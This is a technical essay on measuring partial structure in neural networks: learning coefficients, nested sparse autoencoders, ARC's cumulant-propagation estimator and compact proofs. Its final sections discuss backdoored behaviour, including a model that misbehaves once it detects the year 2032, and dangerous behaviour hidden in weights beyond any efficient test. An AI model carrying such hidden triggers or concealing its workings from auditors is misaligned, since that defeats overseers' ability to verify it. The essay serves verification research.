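| $10^{-4}$ | 0.010 | 6.6 | 0.50 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 0.0031 | 8.3 | 0.52 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.00079 | 10.3 | 1.00 |
| $10^{-8}$ | 0.0000079 | 17.0 | 1.00 |

The definition gives a coefficient of 1. An analyst who ignores errors of $10^{-4}$ can still correctly treat $b$ as free, because it can never change the loss by more than one part in a million. The weight $b$ is partial structure, and the last column shows where it begins to count. The column rises in a sharp step because the two curvatures are so far apart. It would rise steadily in a network with curvatures of every size in between.

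### Estimating the coefficient by disturbing the weights

Nobody can measure such a volume directly in millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead disturb the weights at random and see how much the loss rises. The method, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, starts from the trained weights. Each step moves them slightly down the gradient on a random batch, pulls them back towards the starting point and adds random noise. The estimate is

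$$\hat\lambda=\frac{\text{average loss along the way}-\text{loss at the start}}{T},$$

where $T$ is the temperature, which controls how far uphill the noise can push the weights.

The formula works because the noise raises the average loss by $T/2$ in each direction where the loss rises quadratically, so each such direction contributes ½ to the estimate. The temperature acts as the tolerance. In the example, both weights contribute ½ at $T=10^{-8}$. At $T=10^{-4}$, the noise spreads $b$ over its whole range but raises the loss by only about $10^{-6}/3$, so $b$ contributes 0.003.

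Each sample takes about as much compute as a training step. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) says such estimators need many passes through the data to converge, and proposes a way to estimate the volume from a few samples. However, *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) reports using runs of only 100 steps on Pythia-6.9B.

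Lau and colleagues tested their estimates on networks without ReLUs, where theory gives the true value, and matched it in networks with up to 100 million weights. The true value is unknown for ordinary image classifiers, so their estimates are mainly useful for comparing similar networks. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered the estimate and raised accuracy on new images, although most of the networks fitted their training data almost perfectly. Smaller batches also gave Martin and Mahoney's networks heavier-tailed spectra, so a matrix can look less random while the network as a whole needs less precision.

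Analysts use a much coarser tolerance than the theoretical value. Watanabe's formula sets $1/T$ to $n/\log n$ for $n$ examples, which is about 72,000 for a million examples. Chen and Murfet set $1/T$ to 10 because sampling works better at higher temperatures.

Their paper explains what the estimate then measures. They apply a singular value decomposition to a large table of the probabilities of text continuations. Each component is a pattern in the text, which they call a mode. They prove that if dropping the weak modes hardly changes the model's gradients and losses, it hardly changes the estimate either. Lowering the temperature makes the estimate sensitive to weaker modes, such as rare pairs of neighbouring tokens.

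The proof assumes a limit on the largest curvature that may not hold in practice. With the settings used for Pythia-6.9B, the curvature would have to stay below 30. Chen and Murfet cite a small image classifier where it was about 150, and found no measurements for large language models. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out that the analyst also has to choose how large a neighbourhood to explore. And a single coefficient for the network doesn't show which weights account for it, whereas ordering components by curvature does.

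### A spectrum from memorisation to generalisation

If the coefficient changes with the tolerance, an analyst can measure it at many tolerances and report the curve. Dmitry Vaintrob (2025) proposes this in *the generalization phase diagram* as a way to measure degrees of memorisation. In his example, a student of French learns rules for regular verbs and memorises irregular ones. Comparing training and test accuracy can't separate the two kinds of knowledge, because both kinds of verb appear in any large text.

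They differ in efficiency. In Vaintrob's simplified picture, a network is a collection of circuits, each with a complexity in bits and an effect on the error. A circuit's efficiency is the reduction in log error per bit of complexity. The rule for regular verbs is efficient because it applies to many words. His next post, *the memorization generalization spectrum and learning*, defines the learning coefficient at a given precision as the inverse of efficiency, or the number of bits needed to reduce log error by one more unit. In the example with $a$ and $b$, this is the rate at which the third column of the table grows as the tolerance shrinks.

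*Memorization-generalization in practice* gives a procedure based on this picture. The analyst raises the temperature in equal steps on a logarithmic scale and estimates the coefficient at each one. Noise should disable the least efficient circuits first. A flat stretch in the estimates indicates a group of circuits with the same efficiency, and its length shows how much they reduce the log error in total. A jump marks the temperature at which noise has disabled one group and begins to disable the next. The procedure requires one sampling run per temperature.

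A reader of that post objected that changing the temperature only multiplies the loss by a constant, which leaves the local learning coefficient unchanged. This is true of the coefficient in the limit of small tolerance. Multiplying the example's loss by 100 moves the step from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-4}$, and the final value is still 1. But at a fixed tolerance of $10^{-5}$, the reading rises from 0.52 to 1. Vaintrob's spectrum consists of these intermediate readings, so it is a different quantity from the one Lau and colleagues define.

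The best evidence is from a toy problem. In *efficiency spectra and bucket of circuits cartoons*, Vaintrob describes experiments with Nina Panickssery on networks that add numbers modulo a prime $p$. Such a network can memorise up to $p^2$ sums or learn general circuits that help with all of them. The predicted efficiency, up to constants, is $1/p$ for a general circuit and $1/p^2$ for a memorised sum. The measured coefficients fitted these predictions surprisingly well. This spectrum has two well-separated groups, so a graded method can find a clean split when there is one. Vaintrob knew of no measurements for most of the other tasks he discusses.

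Vaintrob doesn't expect two groups in general. In one of his toy tasks, a program recognises exceptional words by their opening letters, and each longer class of opening has more exceptions and corrects fewer errors. The program can memorise half of a class, which smooths the steps in the curve. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also expect learned algorithms to often behave like ensembles of partial programs and heuristics. Vaintrob warns that real circuits depend on one another and fade gradually, so even the idea of a separate circuit is an approximation.

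The size of the dataset limits how far the spectrum extends. With $D$ examples, a network can always memorise one more, which reduces the error by $1/D$ for a fixed number of bits. A circuit that reduces the error by less per bit has no advantage over memorising, and an analyst can't distinguish it from memorisation. This threshold is the same as the break-even point for the shortest description.

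The spectrum also doesn't show the order in which the network learned the circuits. Suppose one circuit takes 200 bits and lowers the log error by 2, while another takes 10 bits and lowers it by 0.02. The first lowers the log error five times as much per bit, but training tends to find simple circuits early, so the network may learn the second one first. In the experiments on modular addition, the networks memorised sums before they learned the general circuits, and they also lost the memorised sums first as the temperature rose.

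### Nested dictionaries

The directions that a sparse autoencoder finds also depend on scale, in this case the size of its dictionary. A larger dictionary often replaces one direction for a general feature with several directions for narrower ones. Researchers call this feature splitting.

A small example shows why. Suppose French text produces the activation vector $s+f$ and Spanish text produces $s+g$. The shared part $s$ has length 1, the specific parts $f$ and $g$ have length ½, and all three are perpendicular to each other. The best dictionary with one direction uses the average of the two vectors and leaves 10% of the energy unexplained. A dictionary with two directions can store $s+f$ and $s+g$, which leaves no error and needs only one active direction per input. But it then has no separate direction for $s$, which holds 80% of the energy.

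Matryoshka sparse autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, are designed to keep both levels. They train several dictionaries at once, each contained in the next, and add up the reconstruction errors at the chosen sizes $m_1<m_2<\cdots$:

$$\sum_{k}\Big\lVert x-b-\sum_{j\le m_k}z_jd_j\Big\rVert^2.$$

The first few directions have to reconstruct the activations as well as possible on their own, so they need to cover general features, and later directions add detail. In the example, the first direction would be the average of French and Spanish, and the next two would correct it for each language. That takes three directions instead of two, with two active on each input, so the hierarchy makes the description longer.

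A single training run gives the analyst a hierarchy of features and an error at each size. However, the analyst chooses the sizes before training, so a level in the dictionary may reflect that choice more than any natural level in the network. The method also leaves a reconstruction error, with the same uncertainty about what it contains.

Leask and co-authors argued in 2025 that sparse autoencoders don't find canonical units, meaning one complete set of basic features. They found that larger dictionaries contained features that smaller ones had missed, as well as finer versions of features the smaller ones had. A second autoencoder could also break some of a dictionary's directions into further parts. The number of features in a dictionary therefore depends on the level of description, not only on the network.

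### Borrowing renormalisation from physics

Physicists can describe a flowing liquid without following its molecules. They use renormalisation to move between levels of description. They average over the smallest details, work out the description at the next scale up, and repeat. Some quantities persist or grow at larger scales, while others shrink and can be dropped.

We can distinguish structure from noise in a long list of numbers by how quickly each shrinks when we average the numbers in blocks. Suppose every number is a shared value of 0.1 plus independent noise of size 1. Averaging in blocks of 100 reduces the noise to 0.1, and averaging in blocks of 10,000 reduces it to 0.01, while the shared value stays at 0.1. If what remained after subtracting the shared value shrank only threefold, instead of tenfold, with each hundredfold increase in block size, it would have to be correlated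 over long distances. It would fall between a shared signal and independent noise, and its rate of shrinkage would measure how far it was from each.

It is hard to decide what to average in a network. Molecules affect their neighbours most, but the units in a hidden layer have no natural order, so any proposal needs a substitute for distance. Chen and Murfet use the strength of patterns in the data, and drop the weakest patterns to get what they call an effective distribution. Vaintrob uses efficiency. He suggests that ideas from field theory could separate equally efficient circuits, but leaves the method to later posts. Both proposals offer a way to define levels, but neither has been tested on real language models.

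### Ever longer and faster programs

Another way to order descriptions is by computing time. For AlphaZero, ARC suggests a series that starts with the short program that repeats its training. Each later program is longer but runs faster than the one before. ARC would give the whole series to a mechanistic estimator as advice, an extra input that describes the network's structure.

Saving the weights during training doesn't produce such a series. A copy from halfway through takes as many bits as the final weights and still leaves half the training to do, so it has no advantage over them. A useful intermediate program would have to save time by encoding something about what the network has learned. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues' experiment with rule 54 contains a small series of this kind. The short program applies the rule step by step, and a longer one uses learned patterns to predict the result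 more quickly.

For a network like AlphaZero, one intermediate program might encode general principles of good play, and a longer one might also encode the exceptions. A natural division would appear as a point where a few more bits save a great deal of time, and there would be no such point if every extra bit saved a little time.

ARC has no procedure for finding the programs and no estimate of how much computation one would need, and the post's author calls this part of the agenda half-baked. There is also a theoretical obstacle. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its behaviour. If a network's weights were scrambled like that, nobody could recover the series of programs from the finished network. ARC therefore plans to record structure as it forms during training. The author suspects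 that these records and the series may be closely related, but doesn't claim to understand how.

### Whether a curve only postpones the threshold

One objection to graded measures is that anyone who acts on an analysis still needs a cutoff. An engineer removing memorised text must decide which components to delete, and a researcher interpreting a network must decide when to stop looking. A graded measure would then move the arbitrary choice to a later stage and add new ones. Merullo and colleagues chose to keep 60% of the curvature in three layers. Lau and colleagues' estimate depends on the choice of temperature and neighbourhood, and the results from a nested dictionary depend on the sizes chosen for it.

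The reply is that a curve shows what is lost with each choice. In the example with $a$ and $b$, ignoring $b$ raises the loss by at most a millionth. For OLMo-2, the chosen cut removed nearly all recitation and about a third of the model's score in mathematics. That may suit a developer worried about copyright, but not one who needs the model to do arithmetic. A single figure for the amount of structure in either model would not show these tradeoffs.

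The curve also shows how much the choice of tolerance matters. Where it is flat, the analyst can choose almost any tolerance. The coefficient in the example stays near ½ for every tolerance from $10^{-2}$ down to $10^{-5}$, so the split between $a$ and $b$ meets the stability criterion over that range. Where the curve is steep, reasonable analysts will reach different answers, and each should report the tolerance they used. An analyst who assumes two parts from the start won't learn whether the curve is flat or steep.

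This reply is convincing only if the curve measures error in the right way. Most of these methods use the average loss, so a rare but serious error can change the average by less than the tolerance, as it could with the circuit tests. Sampling more tokens doesn't help, because the error's effect on the average stays just as small.

An analyst can change the cost function to suit the question. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* measures volume by how far the network's predictions move from their original values, instead of by the loss. An analyst could also count only the inputs on which a particular behaviour matters. The same network might have a long flat stretch for grammar and none for arithmetic, and the analyst would need a different cut for each.

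## Verifying a network when part of it is treated as random

Verifying a network means establishing a claim about its behaviour, such as its accuracy or how often it fails dangerously. An analyst who has described part of the network can either estimate the effect of the rest by treating it as random, or prove a bound that holds even in the worst case. The gap between the estimate and the bound grows quickly with the network's depth.

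Suppose a layer adds up 256 errors, each 0.01 in size. If their signs are independent, the total is typically $\sqrt{256}\times 0.01 = 0.16$, but a proof that can't rule out all the signs matching must allow for $256\times 0.01 = 2.56$, which is 16 times as large. If the same thing happens in each of four layers, the factors multiply to $16^4 = 65{,}536$, and the proof can only bound a typical final error of 0.001 at about 66.

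### Competing with random sampling

The standard way to find a network's average output is to run it on random inputs and average the results. ARC wants to do at least as well by reasoning from the weights, and its matching sampling principle is the conjecture that this is always possible. For every architecture, there should be an estimator that takes the weights, a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a piece of advice about as long as the weights or shorter. It should take no longer than about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network $M$, and its estimate $G$ should satisfy

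$$\big(G - \mathbb{E}[M(x)]\big)^2 \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}[M(x)],$$

which is the accuracy that sampling achieves in that time.

As stated, this setup allows the advice to contain the answer. ARC prevents this by giving the network a second input, which acts as a question about the network. The advice can't depend on the question, and the estimator has to be accurate on average over random questions.

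The estimator must also be mechanistic, a term ARC has not formally defined. Suppose an estimator has deduced an average output of 0 for a network with $n$-bit inputs, then runs the network on 100 of the $2^n$ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling method would estimate 1, but a mechanistic estimator would raise its estimate only to $100/2^n$, because its deductions give no reason to expect the other inputs to behave like those 100. If the network does always output 1, ARC expects a short explanation to exist, and the advice should supply it.

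In ARC's example of a 100-bit circuit, the advice is that only 10 of the bits matter. It leaves out the accidental figure of 49%, which the estimator has to find by checking all 1,024 settings of those 10 bits. These 1,024 runs give the exact answer, whereas random sampling with the same number of runs has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, too large to distinguish 49% from 50%.

With time for only 512 runs, the estimator checks half the settings and assumes the other half average 50%. Its typical error is 1.1 points, compared with 2.2 for sampling. The advantage is modest because most of the work is checking random details. For this reason, ARC aims in general only to match sampling, but it expects much larger gains on trained networks, where there is more structure to use.

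### Cumulant propagation, step by step

The main method so far is cumulant propagation. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a probability distribution. First-order cumulants are the averages, and second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Third- and higher-order cumulants measure how far a distribution departs from a normal one, for which they are all zero. The method follows the cumulants of the activations through the network:

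1. Start with the inputs. If they are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, every other cumulant is zero.
2. Multiply by the weight matrix $W$. This step is exact. The means $\mu$ become $W\mu$, the covariances $\Sigma$ become $W\Sigma W^{\mathsf T}$, and higher-order cumulants follow a similar rule.
3. Apply the ReLU. Approximate it by a polynomial that fits well where the unit's values usually fall, and use the polynomial to calculate the new cumulants. Drop cumulants above a chosen order $K$.
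4. Repeat for each layer, and report the final means.

For a single unit whose input is normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the mean after a ReLU is

$$\mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma) + \sigma\,g(\mu/\sigma),$$

where $g$ is the height of the standard bell curve and $\Phi$ is the area to its left. In ARC's networks, a first-layer unit has mean 0 and variance of about 2 before the ReLU. Afterwards it has a mean of 0.56 and a variance of 0.68. If the weights into some second-layer unit add up to 1.2, that unit has a mean of about $1.2 \times 0.56 = 0.68$. Its variance is about 1.36 if the first-layer units are nearly uncorrelated, and the formula then gives a mean of 0.88 after its own ReLU. Nobody has run the network on any input to get this number.

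The method needs random weights to justify dropping terms in step 3. When two units have a joint normal distribution, their covariance after the ReLU can be written as a series in powers of their covariance before it. With random weights, the covariance of two different units is of order $1/\sqrt n$, or about 1/16 at width 256. Its square is about 1/256 and its cube about 1/4,096, so the first few terms are enough.

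A unit's covariance with itself is its variance, which is around 1, so its powers don't shrink. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), Wu, Lecomte and colleagues therefore calculate cumulants with repeated units separately. For odd $K$, they also track one extra number that summarises the next order. The mean squared error then falls in proportion to $1/n^K$ as the width $n$ grows, whereas it would stop falling without these corrections.

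### Results for random networks

For networks of fixed depth and width $n$, Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm reaches a mean squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$ in time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$. Sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. The proof covers polynomial activation functions and requires $\varepsilon^2$ to be of order $1/n^2$ or smaller.

ARC tested ReLU networks of width 256. With four hidden layers, the method beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and in some cases reached the same error with less than 1/100 of the arithmetic. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The method often does worse than sampling when measured by running time, which ARC attributes to code it hasn't seriously tried to optimise.

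The advantage is greater for rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last activation function so that the output was the probability of a unit exceeding 3. Their method used about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples. In that many samples, an event with a probability below about 1 in 5,700 will usually not appear. The method's typical error was still under 30% for probabilities around 1 in 570,000.

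The advantage over sampling shrinks with depth. The best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, they did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most proportional to $(L/n)^K$ for $L$ hidden layers of width $n$. If so, going from 4 to 32 layers at the same width could multiply the error by $8^3 = 512$ when $K$ is 3.

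In May 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened the White-Box Estimation Challenge, a public contest that tests the problem on deeper networks. Contestants write programs that take the weights of a random network and estimate its average activations within a fixed computing budget, by any method. The first main phase used networks 256 wide and 32 layers deep. The best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The organisers then changed the networks to 1,024 wide and 16 layers deep to give cumulant methods a better chance. Submissions for that phase close on 17 October 2026.

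*A technique census of Phase 1*, a survey that a participant compiled with the help of a language model, suggests why estimates get worse with depth. An error in an estimated mean changes little in size from one layer to the next, so small errors from 32 layers accumulate. The benefit of tracking third-order cumulants fell from a factor of 46 at depth 4 to 1.3 at depth 32. The published entry with the lowest raw error combined the two approaches, using a rough calculation to find units that are almost always on or almost always off and sampling for the rest. The survey covers only published methods, and the teams at the top of the leaderboard had published nothing.

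These networks contain no learned structure, so even if an analyst removes all the structure from a deep network and the remainder is perfectly random, that remainder can still be hard to analyse.

### Why training breaks the method

Training can make higher-order cumulants large. Suppose three activations are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the third always equals the product of the first two. Every pair is uncorrelated, so the means and covariances are the same as if all three were independent. A later unit outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(a_1+a_2+a_3-2)$. The sum of the activations is 3 in a quarter of cases and −1 otherwise, so the unit's true average is 0.25. A calculation that treats the sum as normal with mean 0 and variance 3 gives 0.11.

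Tracking third-order cumulants would fix this example, but a layer of 256 units has about 2.8 million triples and 175 million sets of four. In a trained network, a few combinations of any order may matter a great deal. ARC made the same point about a two-layer network in which only the output weights are trained. The network's largest cumulants need not be of low order, so ARC did not expect cumulant propagation to work. In 2025 it reported substantial progress on this case with a different method, but no full solution.

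### Advice as a more structured distribution

Advice could specify which combinations the estimator should track. ARC also suggests a more general kind of advice, which describes a structured distribution that the trained weights look randomly drawn from. Methods that work for typical draws might then work for the trained network.

For example, suppose training adds 0.1 to every weight in the second layer of a 256-wide network. Every unit in that layer then receives an extra 0.1 times the sum of the first layer's activations. This shared term gives any two units a covariance of about 1.7 instead of about 1/16, so the higher powers in step 3 no longer shrink. The weights are now quite typical of a distribution with mean 0.1, though very unusual for one with mean 0. An estimator that included this mean could handle the shared sum separately. For any given value of the sum, the units would again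 be almost uncorrelated, and the original method would apply.

Real networks would need far longer descriptions. ARC allows the advice to be as large as the network and doesn't expect people to be able to read it. One way to get such advice is to compress the network. ARC would first look for an estimator that works without advice on every network that can't be quickly rebuilt by a much shorter program. For any other network, the advice would be the shorter program, and the estimator would analyse that program instead of the network. This assumes that any structure that could mislead the estimator also makes the network compressible.

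The closest example for trained networks is an experiment in which Guth and colleagues redrew the weights from learned distributions. The redrawn networks were several percentage points less accurate than the originals, so the distributions are far too coarse to estimate the probability of an event that happens once in a million inputs.

### Two doubts about advice

ARC does not think the compression idea works quite as stated, because the relevant structure may appear only in something computed from the weights. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Suppose a network begins by applying such a function to its own weights, and its later behaviour depends on the result. Searching through many sets of weights could find one whose result has a special pattern. The weights would still look random, and knowing the pattern would not help anyone rebuild them. The advice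 should then describe the output of the one-way function, but ARC has no general rule for deciding which intermediate result to describe.

Training can also select a circuit that does well by chance. Suppose it tries a million random 10-bit circuits and keeps the one that outputs 1 most often. Each circuit's frequency of 1s varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, so the best of a million will output 1 about 57.6% of the time. No pattern in that circuit's table of outputs explains the excess, which comes only from picking the highest of a million random results.

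An estimator that didn't account for the selection would be less accurate than sampling. With 512 runs, it would check half the settings, measure about 57.6% on those and assume 50% for the rest. Its estimate of 53.8% would be off by 3.8 points, compared with a typical error of 2.2 points for sampling.

The advice must therefore include the fact that the circuit is unusually lucky. ARC's rule is that advice should leave out randomness that arose by accident but include randomness that training selected. Someone who watched the search can report that the circuit is lucky but can't prove it briefly to anyone who has only the finished circuit, so ARC accepts unverifiable advice. It says that requiring verifiable advice would multiply the computing time by the size of the network's description, and doubts that this would be practical.

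Selected luck also complicates the randomness criterion for a clean split. The winning circuit's outputs are random in every respect except their average, so replacing them with fresh, fair coin flips would change the circuit's behaviour. For the split to be clean, the part treated as random must be a typical draw from the distribution after training, which may differ from the initial one.

### AlgZoo and surprise accounting

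ARC's AlgZoo is a set of tiny trained networks for testing how well this approach works. The best-studied ones take a sequence of numbers and output the position of the second-largest. They are recurrent, meaning they apply the same weights to each number in turn.

ARC judges an explanation partly by surprise accounting, which counts the coincidences it leaves unexplained, measured in bits. The total includes any surprising facts the analyst checked along the way, plus whatever is still surprising about the network's accuracy. ARC considers a network fully understood when this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select its weights.

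The method works for a network with 10 weights and sequences of two numbers. ARC checked the signs of all 10 weights and whether 4 of them had magnitudes above 1, which accounts for 14 bits. It then compared pairs of coefficients in four regions of the input, which added 4 bits, and found two further pairs equal to within one part in $2^{11}$, which added 22. These 40 bits give an estimated error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. ARC thinks training plausibly used about as many bits of optimisation, because training probably had to make the last two pairs almost equal.

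Checking every region becomes impractical in deeper networks, where the number of regions grows exponentially. For a network with 32 weights and 98.5% accuracy, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. ARC believes it more or less understands this network.

The network with 432 weights has 16 hidden units and reads ten numbers. ARC worked out that five of the units track quantities such as the largest number so far, or the largest when one position is left out. ARC used the same idea to build a 22-unit network by hand that reaches 99% accuracy, compared with 95.3% for the trained network. But most of the trained network's other 11 units have dense connections that ARC could not interpret, and ARC did not account for the errors in its approximate descriptions of the first five.

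So ARC has a correct account of part of the mechanism but no estimate of the accuracy that competes with sampling. Sampling is hard to beat because 10,000 runs of this tiny network estimate its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC has set the problem as an open challenge. The 2026 contest doesn't address it, because the contest uses random networks. ARC says in the contest's announcement that good estimates for trained networks are difficult to produce even for tiny models.

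### Compact proofs

A proof avoids any assumption about randomness. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, a study funded by ARC, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested how much understanding a network can shorten a proof about it. They trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention layer and no multilayer perceptron, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The transformers' average accuracy was 99.92%.

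All the transformers worked in much the same way. They gave each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copied what they attended to. The researchers turned this account into 102 ways of proving a lower bound on accuracy. In each proof, they assumed the worst-case value for every part of the network that the account left out.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
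|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Check simplified inputs | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Bound the parts separately | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for shared variables | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |
| Low-rank approximations, with careful error bounds | $2^{21}$ | 61.0% |
| Low-rank approximations, with error bounds from singular values only | $2^{22}$ | 0.0003% |

The first proof runs the transformer on all 16.8 million sequences. The second uses the fact that if such a transformer is right on certain sequences with at most three distinct numbers, it must also be right on related sequences with four. The second proof takes about 4 million times less computation, and its bound is less than 5 points lower.

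The proofs that need less computation handle parts of the network separately, so they can combine worst cases that never occur together. For example, if one part contributes $y$ and another $-y$, where $y$ is between 0 and 10, their sum is always 0. Minimising each part separately gives 0 and −10, which only proves that the sum is at least −10. The correction in the table moves the average effect of the shared variable from one part to the other before minimising, which recovers the exact answer in this example. In the transformers, it raised the proved accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%.

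These transformers also had an exceptionally clear gap between structure and remainder. The matrix that determines how much attention each number receives had a largest singular value of about 7,800 and a second-largest of about 13, so its rank-one part approximates it very well. Proofs that required little computation gave tighter bounds for networks where the gap was wider.

But this matrix is a product of several smaller ones. When the researchers approximated each factor by a rank-one matrix and allowed for the worst possible combination of errors, the error bound was orders of magnitude too large for the proof to establish anything useful. Multiplying out the matrices shows that the errors don't build up, but this makes the proof longer. Gross and colleagues call this the problem of compounding structureless error, and suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors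 stay small. So a clean split by the gap criterion is not enough for a short proof.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a general test of interpretability results, because an accurate and simple explanation should give a tight bound from a short proof. It lists follow-up work by Wu and others in 2024 and by Jaburi and others in 2025. Gross and colleagues instead suggest replacing worst-case bounds with the kind of typical-case argument that ARC studies. That would avoid the compounding, but the result would no longer be a proof.

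### What partial structure does to each strategy

A proof based on an incomplete description of a network's structure is weaker but still valid, because it allows for the worst case from any regularity the analyst has not described, even a harmless one. An estimate that treats the rest of the network as random can be wrong if that part contains undescribed regularities, and nothing in the calculation will show the error.

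The damage can be large even when the regularity is slight. If each of $n$ errors has size $\sigma$ and every pair has correlation $\rho$, the typical size of their total is

$$\sigma\sqrt{n\,\big(1+(n-1)\rho\big)}.$$

The table applies this to the 256 errors of size 0.01. Its last column assumes that each of four layers multiplies the error by the same factor, and shows how much larger the final error would be than an estimate that assumes independence.

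| Correlation between errors | Typical total | Underestimate after four layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | none |
| 0.001 | 0.18 | 1.6 times |
| 0.01 | 0.30 | 13 times |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 700 times |
| 1 | 2.56 | 65,536 times |

A correlation of 0.01 is hard to see in any one pair of errors, but its effects add up over 32,640 pairs. The problem gets worse with width. With 10,000 errors, the same correlation makes the total 10 times as large as it would be if the errors were independent.

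An analyst can partly guard against missed structure by comparing estimates with samples. If the estimated average is 0.90 but a million runs average 0.85, some structure is missing from the description. This check works for common behaviour, where sampling alone would have been good enough, but not for events too rare to appear in the samples, where a mechanistic estimate would be most useful.

### When most of the behaviour is explained

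Interpretability results are often percentages, such as the share of a model's loss or variance that a description accounts for. These averages give almost no information about rare failures. A description that leaves out a one-in-a-million failure can still match the network on 99.9999% of inputs.

Proofs about averages have the same limitation. Even the exact figure of 99.92% for the transformers allows for about 13,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million sequences, and it doesn't show which ones. The bound of 95.3% allows for nearly 800,000. To rule out a failure that happens once in a million inputs, an analyst would need a much tighter bound or a proof about that specific failure.

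Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, explains that such failures matter even if they almost never happen in testing, because they can become much more likely when the inputs change. His example is a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Testing before then might never reveal the failure, even though every input might trigger it afterwards.

ARC's example of why structure is useful also shows how partial structure can affect a rare-event estimate. Suppose a detector reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If an analyst knows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is $10^{-18}$, and the analyst can estimate it one condition at a time with about 3 million samples. Direct sampling would take around $10^{18}$ samples.

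Now suppose that one input in a billion contains a trigger that makes all three conditions true. Each condition becomes only 0.1% more common, and the correlation between any two of them is about 0.001. But the probability of a catastrophe is now at least $10^{-9}$, a billion times the estimate. An analyst who treated that correlation as noise would miss nearly all of the risk, despite explaining nearly everything about when each condition holds.

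An analyst checking average accuracy may be able to ignore a correlation of 0.001. Checking rare events requires a much finer tolerance, and the analyst has to describe more of the partial structure instead of treating it as random. A percentage of explained behaviour is useful for verification only if the analyst also states which behaviours it covers and how small an error the measurement could have missed.

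### Structure that no efficient test can find

The trigger in the last example might be findable with enough effort, but in the worst case it isn't. If cryptographers are right that programs can be scrambled to conceal how they work, someone could hide dangerous behaviour in a network's weights where no efficient analysis would detect it. The remainder would pass every practical test of randomness and still contain the behaviour, so adding more tests would only help catch structure that arose by accident.

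This result is about deliberately scrambled networks. It means that a method intended to work for every possible network can't rely on the finished weights alone, but it doesn't show that ordinary training hides structure so well.

ARC's plan to record structure during training is meant to avoid this problem. Someone who is present when a pseudorandom generator starts can write down the seed. In the same way, whenever training added a fact or a rule to the network, a parallel process would add it to the advice. ARC's formal version requires this process to take at most a constant factor longer than training. If the two took equally long, developing a model would cost twice as much, which ARC considers a small expense for avoiding a catastrophe.

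ARC compares the plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, and the inductive step is a rule for updating the advice after each change to the weights. The base case is now solved for wide, shallow networks, but ARC has no such rule for realistic training. Even if ARC had one, only a developer who had kept the records could use it. Anyone who had only the finished weights would be limited to what efficient tests can find.
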